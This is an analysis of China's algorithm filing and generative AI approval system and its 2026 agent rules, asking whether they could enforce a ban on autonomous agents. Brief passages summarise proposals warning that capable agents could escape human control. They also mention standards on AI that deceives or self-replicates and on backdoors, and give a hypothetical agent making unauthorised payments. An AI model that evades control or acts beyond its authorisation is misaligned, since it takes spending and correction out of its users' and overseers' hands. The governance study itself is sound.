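# Could China's algorithm filing and generative AI approval rules enforce a ban on autonomous AI agents?

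## China's filing system and what a ban on autonomous agents would require

China requires companies to file certain public-facing algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The requirement began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, and new rules extended it in 2023 to generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. Officials or their contractors also test these generative systems before launch. The public register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

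An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts without human approval of each consequential action. Some researchers outside China want governments to ban such systems, or at least the most capable ones, while still allowing AI that works as a tool. China has not proposed such a ban, so any account of how its regulators would enforce one is hypothetical. Chinese policy encourages agents, most recently in an opinion that the CAC and two other central bodies issued on 8 May 2026. But the filing system already does part of what a ban would require, because it keeps at least some AI services off the market until the regulator has accepted them.

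### The regulator and the meaning of filing

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a small office under the State Council (China's cabinet) responsible for cleaning up the internet and managing online content. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council put a reorganised office in charge of online content and its policing in 2014, and a 2018 restructuring placed it under the Central Committee of the Communist Party. It is now one institution with two names, acting as the CAC in state business and as the office of a party commission on cyberspace in party business. The CAC writes rules, grants licences and imposes penalties, and it has provincial and city branches. The telecommunications ministry and the police also hold powers of their own under Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law.

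The CAC's party standing makes it stronger and less predictable than its written powers suggest. In July 2021 it opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi sold shares in New York, although Chinese rules at the time did not require approval for the sale. Eight days later the CAC published a draft rule that would require such reviews for large holders of personal data. It fined DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022 but did not publish the full decision. The case shows the CAC acting before it had written the rule, but it is weak evidence about AI because it concerned data and a foreign share listing.

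"Filing" translates *beian*, which means placing something on record. Chinese officials used it long before anyone applied it to algorithms. It is formally lighter than a licence, because a company submits documents and the authority records them and issues a number. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Translation*, follow this form. Article 24 gives a provider ten working days after its service starts to file, and Article 25 has the CAC grant the filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in that article, so on this text alone the CAC could hardly use filing to block a service.

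Pi and her co-authors nevertheless call the system pre-market approval, because officials check submissions and a company that fails to complete its filing can face consequences. It may be unable to launch its product, or app stores may remove it. Their description best fits the heavier procedure for large generative models, in which a company goes through rounds of consultation and testing with its local CAC office. They find no explicit legal basis for this arrangement, so the power to hold a product back comes more from administrative practice than from the wording of the filing rules.

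Officials get mostly documents from an ordinary filing. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the register's user manual in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* and found that companies must name their training datasets, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The public sees a short summary. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code or direct access to the algorithm.

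### The instruments

The system is based on four sets of rules that the CAC issued alone or with other agencies, one technical standard, and one law.

- The 2018 security assessment provisions took effect on 30 November 2018. They oblige online services that can sway or mobilise the public to assess their own security and to report the result to the local CAC branch and the police. Creemers (2018), in *Translation*, notes that they add no new limits on content and instead increase the duty of self-inspection.
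- The 2022 recommendation algorithm provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and created the algorithm filing. Their scope is wider than the name suggests, since Article 2 also covers generative algorithms and those for "dispatching and decision-making".
- The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the text in English; under Article 13, app stores must check that a service has its assessment and filing in order.
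- The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. In AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from generative services that can influence or mobilise the public. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.
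- The national safety standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, and its introduction, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), links them to filing, testing and evaluation. A standard of this type is a recommendation, though regulators use such standards to judge compliance, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.
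- The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to support AI research and also to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The amendment raises penalties too: the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) puts the new maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties at 2 million yuan (about US$286,000), up from 100,000, where the consequences are grave.

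China has no general AI law. Legal 500 reports that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. Two groups of Chinese scholars have written drafts, which have no legal force. The draft from the group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes licences for high-risk AI activities.

### The public-opinion test

A company usually has to assess and file only if its service has "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity" (the "public-opinion test" for short).

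Pi and her co-authors write that the regulations do not explicitly define these words. Article 2 of the 2018 provisions lists examples, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities". This last category nearly repeats the phrase it is supposed to explain, so a company with a new kind of AI product cannot tell from the text whether it is covered. City-level officials can also demand an assessment by written notice. In practice the CAC has read the test broadly. Pi and her co-authors report that filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based.

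The public-opinion test comes from a regulator whose main worry in 2018 was unrest spreading online, and it concerns a service's effect on an audience, not its autonomy. A chatbot that only answers questions from the public meets the test as the CAC applies it, although it takes no action in the world. The test would not cover an agent that a wholesaler runs overnight to reorder stock and pay suppliers, because the agent doesn't address the public, even though it spends money unsupervised. If a ban kept this test as its trigger, it would catch agents on sale to consumers and miss many that work inside firms.

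### Providers, technical supporters and users

The rules assign duties by role. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a provider offers the service, a technical supporter supplies technology to the provider, and a user makes or spreads content with the service. Organisations and individuals can hold any of these roles.

Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a travel-booking app on it, and a customer tells the app to plan a holiday. The app company is the provider, the model company is its technical supporter, and the customer is the user. Both companies may have to file. AGORA's English text of Article 19 is unclear, but under the translation in the legal database CYRILLA, technical supporters follow the same filing procedure as providers. In the 2025 data from Pi and her co-authors, technical support for generative AI made up 20 per cent of the register, while generative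 services offered directly to end users made up 67.3 per cent.

Article 22 of the 2023 Measures also counts a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider. This would help the regulator enforce a ban, because it could act against the maker of the model or the maker of the app.

The state regulates users through providers rather than requiring users to file. Providers must verify the real identity of deep synthesis users. Under Article 14 of the 2023 Measures, they must also warn, restrict or cut off anyone who uses a generative service for illegal ends, and report the matter. These rules depend on there being a company between the user and the model. There is no such company when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it as an agent on a home computer.

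### What the proposed bans would forbid

The proposals for restricting autonomous or superintelligent AI differ in what they target and in the stage at which they would act.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that highly capable systems with goals of their own could escape human control, and they propose building a "Scientist AI" instead. One part of it generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions and attaches probabilities to its answers. The design leaves out goals and action in the world. Bengio and colleagues present a research programme and urge policymakers to favour it, but they do not draft a prohibition. Their design offers a possible legal line between AI that explains and AI that acts. The line is hard to maintain in software, because a programmer can turn a question-answering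 model into an agent with a short loop that prompts the model for its next action and then carries it out.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI that lacks one of the three could continue as a regulated tool. His hard limit, however, is on computation, with no training run above 10^27 operations and no system running at more than 10^20 operations per second. Below those caps, systems that combine all three properties would face the heaviest safety requirements and strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm without proof of fault.

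The strictest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. They would also track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Present-day AI applications would stay available. Because the treaty restricts the scale of training and the direction of research, a modest agent built on an existing model could remain legal.

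China's filing rules apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public. Of the three texts, the Berkeley treaty would apply almost entirely before a public launch, and Aguirre's caps would apply whether or not a system was ever released to the public. A ban on releasing autonomous agents would be closest to what the CAC does today, but none of the three texts proposes a ban in that form.

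### The jobs of an enforcer

Any version of the ban would require government officials to do several things. The CAC already does the first two for many AI services.

1. Get systems declared. Officials cannot judge a system that they do not know exists.
2. Test them. A company's description will not settle whether a product is an agent, because the same model can answer questions in one product and operate a bank account in another.
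3. Define what is banned. A compute cap gives officials a number to check. "Autonomous" has no agreed measure, and the definition must say how much human approval is enough.
4. Refuse. The authority needs the legal power to turn away a system whose paperwork is complete and accurate.
5. Reach systems that never become public. Training runs and agents inside companies matter most to the authors who fear superintelligence, and Article 2 of the 2023 Measures leaves non-public development and use outside the rules.
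6. Find the undeclared. A company files today because filing opens the market to it. Once a product is illegal, its maker gains nothing by declaring it, so officials would need other ways to discover it.
7. Punish companies, heavily enough that a profitable agent is not worth the risk.
8. Reach individuals who assemble agents from open-weight models and free software, with no provider to file or to cut them off.

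## How a generative AI service is filed, tested and approved

Companies declare AI services through three CAC procedures. The algorithm filing, introduced in 2022, is mostly paperwork. The generative AI filing, added in 2023, is the only one in which officials run hands-on tests of models before launch. Application registration is a lighter provincial procedure for products that call a model already on file. A public chatbot often needs the algorithm filing plus one of the other two, a combination Chinese practitioners call "double filing".

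### Algorithm filing

The algorithm filing applies to services that meet the public-opinion test. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists five types of algorithm it covers: those that generate content, push personalised items, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch and decide.

One company can file the same model twice. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model as a provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for products that it sells to businesses. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.)

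The company files through a national online portal. Pi and colleagues studied the manuals and templates and found that the forms cover three subjects. The first is the identity of the company and the person responsible for the algorithm, supported by a business licence, identity documents and a signed letter of commitment. The second is the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture, logic and risk controls. The third is the product, including what each function does, how users reach it and how many people use it each month.

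The security self-assessment is the longest document. The CAC has written separate templates for seven types of algorithm, two of them generative. In the comparison by Pi and her co-authors, only the template for scheduling and dispatch algorithms, such as those that assign drivers to orders, has a section for evaluating the algorithm's decisions. The two generative templates cover the security of the model and its data instead. So a company that files an agent as a generative service does not have to evaluate the agent's decisions.

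Accounts differ on which office handles the filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, write that companies file with the central CAC. According to *CAC Filing System*, a guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with filings, the provincial office reviews the filing first, within ten working days, and then forwards it to the central CAC. Bit Wise's lawyers called the procedure relatively easy and largely a formality.

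The process can still be slow. The 2022 rules give the CAC 30 working days once the materials are complete, but Tech Jacks Solutions puts the usual time at two to five months or more. Part of the difference may be that officials can send a file back with questions before they consider it complete.

The CAC publishes accepted filings in batches, as Word documents. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The CAC offers no public search tool, so Pi and her co-authors had to download and combine the documents to analyse them.

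### Generative AI filing

A company must go through the heavier procedure if it offers the public a generative model that it controls. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina, includes companies that train their own model, change the weights of someone else's, or run an open-source model on their own servers. The procedure generally doesn't cover internal use. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials sometimes also apply it to products meant only for business customers.

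Most generative services probably go through the algorithm filing, and officials then ask for more from those that face the public. *China Trends and Developments*, written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, instead divides the two filings by component. If a product combines a generative model with search and ranking algorithms, it says, the company puts the model through the generative AI filing and the other two through the algorithm filing. The algorithm register does not fit that division neatly, because most of its entries are generative services or technical support for them.

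The company applies through the cyberspace office of its home province, and the filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it. Lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of the steps in between. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, and others that they only forward documents to the national CAC. They also disagreed about whether the company starts the process or waits for a request from the CAC. Practice may differ by province.

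The file contains everything in an ordinary algorithm filing, plus an extended self-assessment, the user service agreement, the rules staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Sabio adds that the company must describe the model's version, training methods, computing resources and outside dependencies, and be able to document the source of its training data with licences, contracts or collection records. Yin and her co-authors list human oversight among the required disclosures. This is the part of the file most relevant to an agent ban, but developers only have to describe their oversight, and there is no published minimum that a product must meet.

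Officials then use the model themselves. The company opens test accounts for the provincial office, gives it access to all the relevant functions and names a technician who can answer questions. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies for this work, but didn't name the agencies. No official document explains what the testers look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the content of the model's answers matters most.

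Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the procedure takes three to six months, while Sabio warns that no office guarantees a time. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials claimed that one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the average to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That average depends on when officials start counting. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that companies almost always consult the provincial office informally before they apply, which adds one to three months for foreign firms.

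A company that passes receives a filing number and must show it, with the name of the model, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), one filed service changed its information in September and October 2026. The CAC had more than 1,100 services on file at the start of that period, and AI companies update their models often, so either most updates do not count as changes or companies do not report them. A developer could file a plain chatbot and add the ability to act in a later version, so regulators enforcing an agent ban would need to ensure that such updates count as changes and are reported.

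### What the tests measure

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced a technical document called TC260-003. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has an annex on risks and another on assessment methods, and the second takes up more than half of the document. Both are labelled "informative", which in a technical standard means they give guidance but set no requirements.

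According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It also needs two banks of at least 500 prompts each, one of prompts the model must refuse and one of prompts it must not refuse. The second bank is there because a model can pass a safety test by refusing everything, and officials count excessive refusal as a fault.

| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
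|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Prompts the model must refuse | 300 prompts | at least 95% refused |
| Prompts the model must answer | 300 prompts | at most 5% refused |

The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 terms across 17 of the risks, and the company must update it every week. According to Sabio, the current standard also requires companies, among other things, to check the model for hidden backdoors and to separate the computers used for training from those that serve users.

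The listed risks concern words and pictures. The annex on risks is titled "main safety risks of training data and generated content", a scope that covers little of what a system does after it produces output. CSET, which translated TC260-003, counted more than 30 named risks in the document and highlighted bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, along with guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history. None of these is a risk of autonomous action, and none of the tests in the table checks for it. Tests for backdoors and for prompts that trick the model come closer, since an attacker could use either to take over an agent, but they measure security against outsiders.

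TC260-003 also contained a remark about AI that deceives people or replicates itself, two abilities that would matter to people who want agents banned. But a remark affects a filing only if a test goes with it, and none of the pass marks above covers either ability.

A question-and-answer test would also miss most of what makes an agent risky. An assistant that manages a small firm's purchases could give 1,000 acceptable answers, including a correct explanation of why it should ask before spending money, and then pay a supplier without asking. A tester would have to give it a budget and a task with many steps, and watch what it did. The pass mark would have to be stricter too. One unacceptable answer in ten may be tolerable in a chatbot that also has a keyword filter, but few people would accept a purchasing agent that made an unauthorised payment in one task out of ten.

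The test accounts already let officials use the product as a customer would. Officials could also use these accounts to give the product tasks, but someone would first have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a failure.

It is less clear whether companies fully meet the present standard. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Pi and her co-authors are also unsure that the authorities can verify such detailed submissions.

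### A chatbot's passage through the process

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to sell a chatbot to the public. The steps in this example follow the accounts of Bit Wise, Sabio and Tech Jacks Solutions.

The company first makes an informal visit to the Zhejiang provincial office, where staff explain what they currently expect, and then submits the ordinary algorithm filing online. Because the chatbot is open to the public, officials also ask for the generative AI filing.

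The company now runs its own tests. The model answers 870 of 1,000 questions acceptably, but the pass mark is 900. Engineers retrain the model to be more cautious, and the figure rises to 940. But the model now refuses 24 of 300 harmless prompts, and the limit is 15. The engineers make it less cautious until it passes both tests, then write up the results and submit the file.

Testers at the provincial office log in with the accounts provided and find that a filter described in the self-assessment does not work in the live product. Sabio says such mismatches are a common reason for delay. The company repairs the filter, and the testers come back with a new list of answers they dislike. Bit Wise's lawyers describe several such rounds, in which the company keeps adjusting its model until the CAC is satisfied. The company receives comments but never a refusal, and its product stays off the market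 while it responds. When the comments stop, it gets its number and can launch.

Officials stay in contact with the provider afterwards and may carry out spot checks without notice. Bit Wise compares this relationship to the one between the CAC and ordinary online platforms, whose content the CAC supervises from day to day.

The public record of a real company contains much less detail. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, had two entries in the algorithm register when Pi and her co-authors counted. The earlier one appeared in the June 2024 batch, so officials had DeepSeek on record seven months before that launch. But the public entries don't show what tests its models went through or how many rounds the tests took.

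### Application registration

Most companies that sell AI products build software around someone else's model and pay for access through a programming interface. If the model is already on file, the company can use application registration. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* describes the result as an "online launch number", which the product has to display.

The provincial office handles registration alone. The company submits a simplified set of documents that relies on the underlying model's filing, and Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the process takes two to three months. The office may still examine the service, but it normally does not review the model's training and data again. Pi and her co-authors describe registration as record-keeping, in which the office does not approve the substance beforehand. The company remains responsible for its own content controls,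 privacy rules and complaints channel.

Sabio distinguishes registration from full filing by whether the company changes the model's weights. A company that adds prompt templates to a filed model can probably register. Connecting the model to a collection of documents often requires only registration too, depending on the architecture and the local office. If the company fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or materially alters its safety layer, it will probably need the full filing. A product that calls an unfiled foreign model generally cannot use registration.

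This distinction is a problem for a ban on agents. A short software loop can turn a language model into an agent without changing its weights, so by Sabio's criteria such a product could qualify for registration. The national CAC would have tested the model's answers, but a provincial office would handle the software that makes it autonomous, under the lighter procedure.

The registered products vary widely. Sabio's examples from the CAC's list for May and June 2026 include a singing and songwriting tool from Tencent Music, customer service for the ride-hailing company DiDi, a financial assistant, a hospital's medical tool and a dictionary. Beijing's citizen hotline registered the "12345 intelligent agent". Companies use "agent" for anything from a scripted help desk to software that acts unsupervised, so the name does not show how much the product does on its own.

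The same uncertainty affects the list of full filings. In September 2026 the CAC announced three services that run on mobile phones, including Honor's "YOYO Claw" and Xiaomi's "miclaw", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Those two names suggest that the services are agents. To find every autonomous product on the two lists, a regulator would have to check the companies' files and probably the products themselves.

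### The size of the registers

The algorithm register and the list of generative AI services are separate and count different things. Pi and her co-authors found 5,822 entries in the algorithm register as of November 2025. That is about 130 a month since filing became mandatory in March 2022, although most were added after mid-2023. Of the organisations that filed, 76 per cent had a single entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Subsidies may have raised the totals, since Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

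The generative lists are smaller and growing faster. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services, and provincial offices had registered 955 applications.

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered | New per month, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 | 65 |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 | 47 |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 | 61 |
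| May–Jun 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 | 94 |
| Jul–Aug 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 | 129 |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 | 179 |

All the counts come originally from CAC notices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 counts, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports those for January and February. Digital Policy Alert also has the figures for March and April. The summer figures appear in two news items from 第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The monthly rates are calculated by simple division, and the April totals by adding the earlier numbers.

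The CAC accepted about 37 full filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations rose from about 28 a month to 52 over the same periods, and reached 112 a month in September and October. Registrations have outnumbered filings since July, after trailing them in every earlier period. The fastest growth is therefore now in registration, the procedure with the lightest review. Agents built on filed models would add to the number of registrations.

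The work is also unevenly spread. Beijing had 216 models on file at the end of February 2026, 27 per cent of the national total. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports that the city had also registered 147 applications by early January, about a third of the country's. A ban on agents would therefore depend heavily on how a few local offices interpreted it.

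None of the counts includes applications that failed or companies that gave up. Outsiders cannot work out a rate of refusal from them.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise compares nearly opposite readings of this system by two scholars of Chinese technology policy. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence to launch. Matt Sheehan, whose earlier work with Du examined the register's manual, wrote that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. If Sheehan is right, the CAC decides which models the public may use rather than just keeping a list of them, and a ban could start from that power.

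The text of the rules supports Zhang. The filing deadline falls after launch, which would make no sense for a licence, and the 2023 Measures refer back to the 2022 procedure. Tech Jacks Solutions also points out that there are no publicly known refusals. In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify the filing of large models and lower its cost for companies. Beijing's claim of a two-month average suggests that some offices have tried to simplify the process.

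How the generative AI filing works in practice supports Sheehan's view. Officials use the model before the public does, ask for changes and wait for them. Bit Wise concludes that officials can keep a product offline if its content controls or other safety features do not satisfy them. Pi and her co-authors reach a similar view from the documents and add that launching without a filing number is illegal. These two sources are not fully independent of Sheehan, since he commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article and Pi and her co-authors cite his work. Still, the details about test accounts and repeated rounds of review come from lawyers who had taken companies through the process.

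The lack of refusals is weaker evidence for Zhang's view than it seems. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company whose model does not pass adjusts it and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. An authority that can delay approval indefinitely can control the market without ever refusing an application.

It is hard to tell from public figures how many models officials have held back. In a May 2024 count, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Officials may have been holding back some of the rest, but some developers may not have applied yet. Academic institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the other 245 would be about 56 per cent.

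The two scholars are probably describing different parts of the same system. Zhang's account fits the algorithm filing and application registration, where officials mainly check and record documents. Sheehan's fits the generative AI filing, which works as a licence but has no fixed deadline, no published list of what the testers check and no formal letter of refusal. A lawyer explained the origin of this arrangement to Bit Wise: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

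This informality makes the generative AI filing easy to adapt. The CAC could begin asking about autonomy next month, through the same accounts and rounds of comments, without announcing a new rule. Whether it could lawfully withhold approval to ban a whole type of product is a separate question. The informality also makes the procedure unstable. Bit Wise's lawyers reported that requirements changed within months and differed between companies. One said that the CAC was considering keeping the full review for a smaller group of high-risk models because it struggled with the number of filings. That change could help enforce a ban if officials ranked autonomous agents as high-risk. If they ranked models only by the political sensitivity of their answers, a purchasing agent whose answers are uncontroversial would move to the lighter procedure.

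## How Chinese rules define and treat AI agents

Officials would need an agreed definition of an agent before they could ask about autonomy during a filing. China has had an official one since 8 May 2026, when the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued Implementation Opinions on agents (the 2026 Agent Opinions). The document was meant mainly to promote agents, and 19 of its 38 numbered items describe fields in which the state wants them used, from factory scheduling to court paperwork.

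### The official definition

The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Opinions do not explain these five abilities. On an ordinary reading, a system perceives when it takes in a screen or a sensor reading, and remembers when it carries information from one step to the next. It decides when it chooses the next step, interacts when it deals with people or other software, and executes when it carries out the step.

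This definition is broad. It does not require a language model, so a warehouse robot can qualify. It does not require an audience either, so it clearly covers the wholesaler's overnight purchasing agent, which falls outside the public-opinion test that the CAC uses to trigger filing. That makes the definition a better starting point for a ban than that test.

The definition doesn't specify how long a system must work alone, how serious its actions must be or how capable the underlying model must be. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because in the Chinese sentence it comes before "perception" and may or may not apply to the other four abilities. If it applies to all five, a system that asks permission before every action would not be an agent, because it doesn't execute autonomously. The rest of the document suggests that it doesn't apply to all five, because systems that leave some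 decisions to their users are still called agents. An official gave phone assistants, assistants that manage a device and cloud-based agents as examples of agents in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

So the official category is much wider than the one a ban would target. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the Chinese words for agents into those built on *daili*, a representative who acts for someone else, and those that stress the system's independence. The Opinions use a word from the second group, *zhinengti*, "intelligent entity". Some Chinese writers use the narrower term *zizhu zhinengti*, "autonomous intelligent entity". A ban could adopt that term, but its drafters would still have to define "autonomous".

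### Which decisions belong to the user

Item 6 of the Opinions comes closest to a definition of autonomy. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make by itself. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does autonomously and has the final say over it.

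For example, a travel assistant might compare trains without asking, buy a ticket once the user had authorised the purchase, and leave the user to decide whether to take out a loan for the trip. This split is only illustrative, because the Opinions do not assign any action to any class. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves open, including whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers, submit government forms, approve loans or control industrial equipment.

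Lawmakers could use this scheme as the basis for a ban by listing the consequential actions and prohibiting any product that leaves one of them to the agent. The list would be long and contentious, but officials could check products against each entry.

The user's final say is a limited safeguard because the Opinions do not require the user to decide *before* the agent acts. A company could argue that a stop button and a history of past actions are enough. If an agent pays the wrong supplier at 3 a.m. and reports it at 8, the user can order it to stop, but the money may be gone. An agent could therefore comply with item 6 and still be the kind of system that a ban would forbid.

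### Sensitive sectors and everyday uses

Under item 11, the authorities should supervise agents according to where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit, and can require filings, tests and product recalls. The Opinions give daily entertainment and office work as examples of lower-risk fields, where companies assess their own compliance and report information. Platforms and industry bodies do most of the supervision in these fields.

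The power to decide which uses to permit is the most like a ban. A financial regulator could let agents sort loan applications but forbid them to approve any. Recall would also be useful, since it would let officials act against a product already on the market. Recalling software would presumably mean withdrawing a version or switching it off remotely, though the Opinions do not explain this.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors either. Geopolitechs expects the stricter treatment in finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that at least those four would count as sensitive.

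This division by sector is the wrong basis for a ban. A hospital agent that drafts reports for a doctor to sign could face filing and testing, while an office agent that works all night without supervision could need only a self-assessment. General-purpose agents are also hard to classify, because the same product may choose a film and transfer money. People who want to ban highly capable agents worry about this generality, which sorting by sector does not measure.

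### Legal force

The Opinions are a policy document with no effective date, no penalties and no procedure for companies to file an agent. Under Item 11, officials should apply filing, testing and recall in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so those measures need a legal basis elsewhere. Many of the other items use verbs such as "explore", "study" and "encourage". When reporters asked about the next steps, the CAC official said the three bodies would improve supporting policies. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, called the document "guidelines".

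Some accounts make it sound stricter. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, describes rules that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The matching passage in item 2 of the translation calls for developing tools to do this, but does not oblige any particular company to use them.

The human-like interaction measures are binding and took effect on 15 July 2026. A claim that the Opinions became enforceable that day appears to come from confusing the two. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom "agents" in their Doubao and Qwen apps because of the measures, which makes the confusion understandable. But the measures apply to services that imitate a person for sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer-service bots and workplace assistants, according to China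 Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). They can therefore cover a companion that only talks, but not a workplace agent that spends money.

Policy documents like this still matter in China because ministries turn them into more specific requirements, as the industry ministry did within six months.

### Checks on phones and app stores

On 6 November 2026 the ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* (2026) describes the notice, which defines agents by the same five abilities as the Opinions do.

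The notice builds on a licence that manufacturers already need. Before a phone can connect to China's networks, its maker must submit it for testing. The maker must now also show during testing that the preinstalled agent works properly with the device, and have the phone assessed for fraud risks. If the device changes significantly after licensing, the maker must report the change and repeat the testing.

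Over-the-air upgrades to an agent follow a separate procedure. The manufacturer must first send the ministry a plan covering timing, affected users, functions and security measures, and then submit a report. It can formally offer the upgraded service only after the ministry has consulted experts. A phone maker that gave a preinstalled chatbot the ability to act would therefore have to go through the ministry, whereas the AI filing system has no clear equivalent for such updates.

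The notice also requires app stores to check that developers have verified their agents for the devices they run on, and to remove agents whose developers have not. App developers declare by electronic signature whether agents may operate their apps, and an agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not agreed. This last rule could be especially useful for a ban, because if the state told the main payment apps to refuse, agents on ordinary phones would lose their easiest way to spend money.

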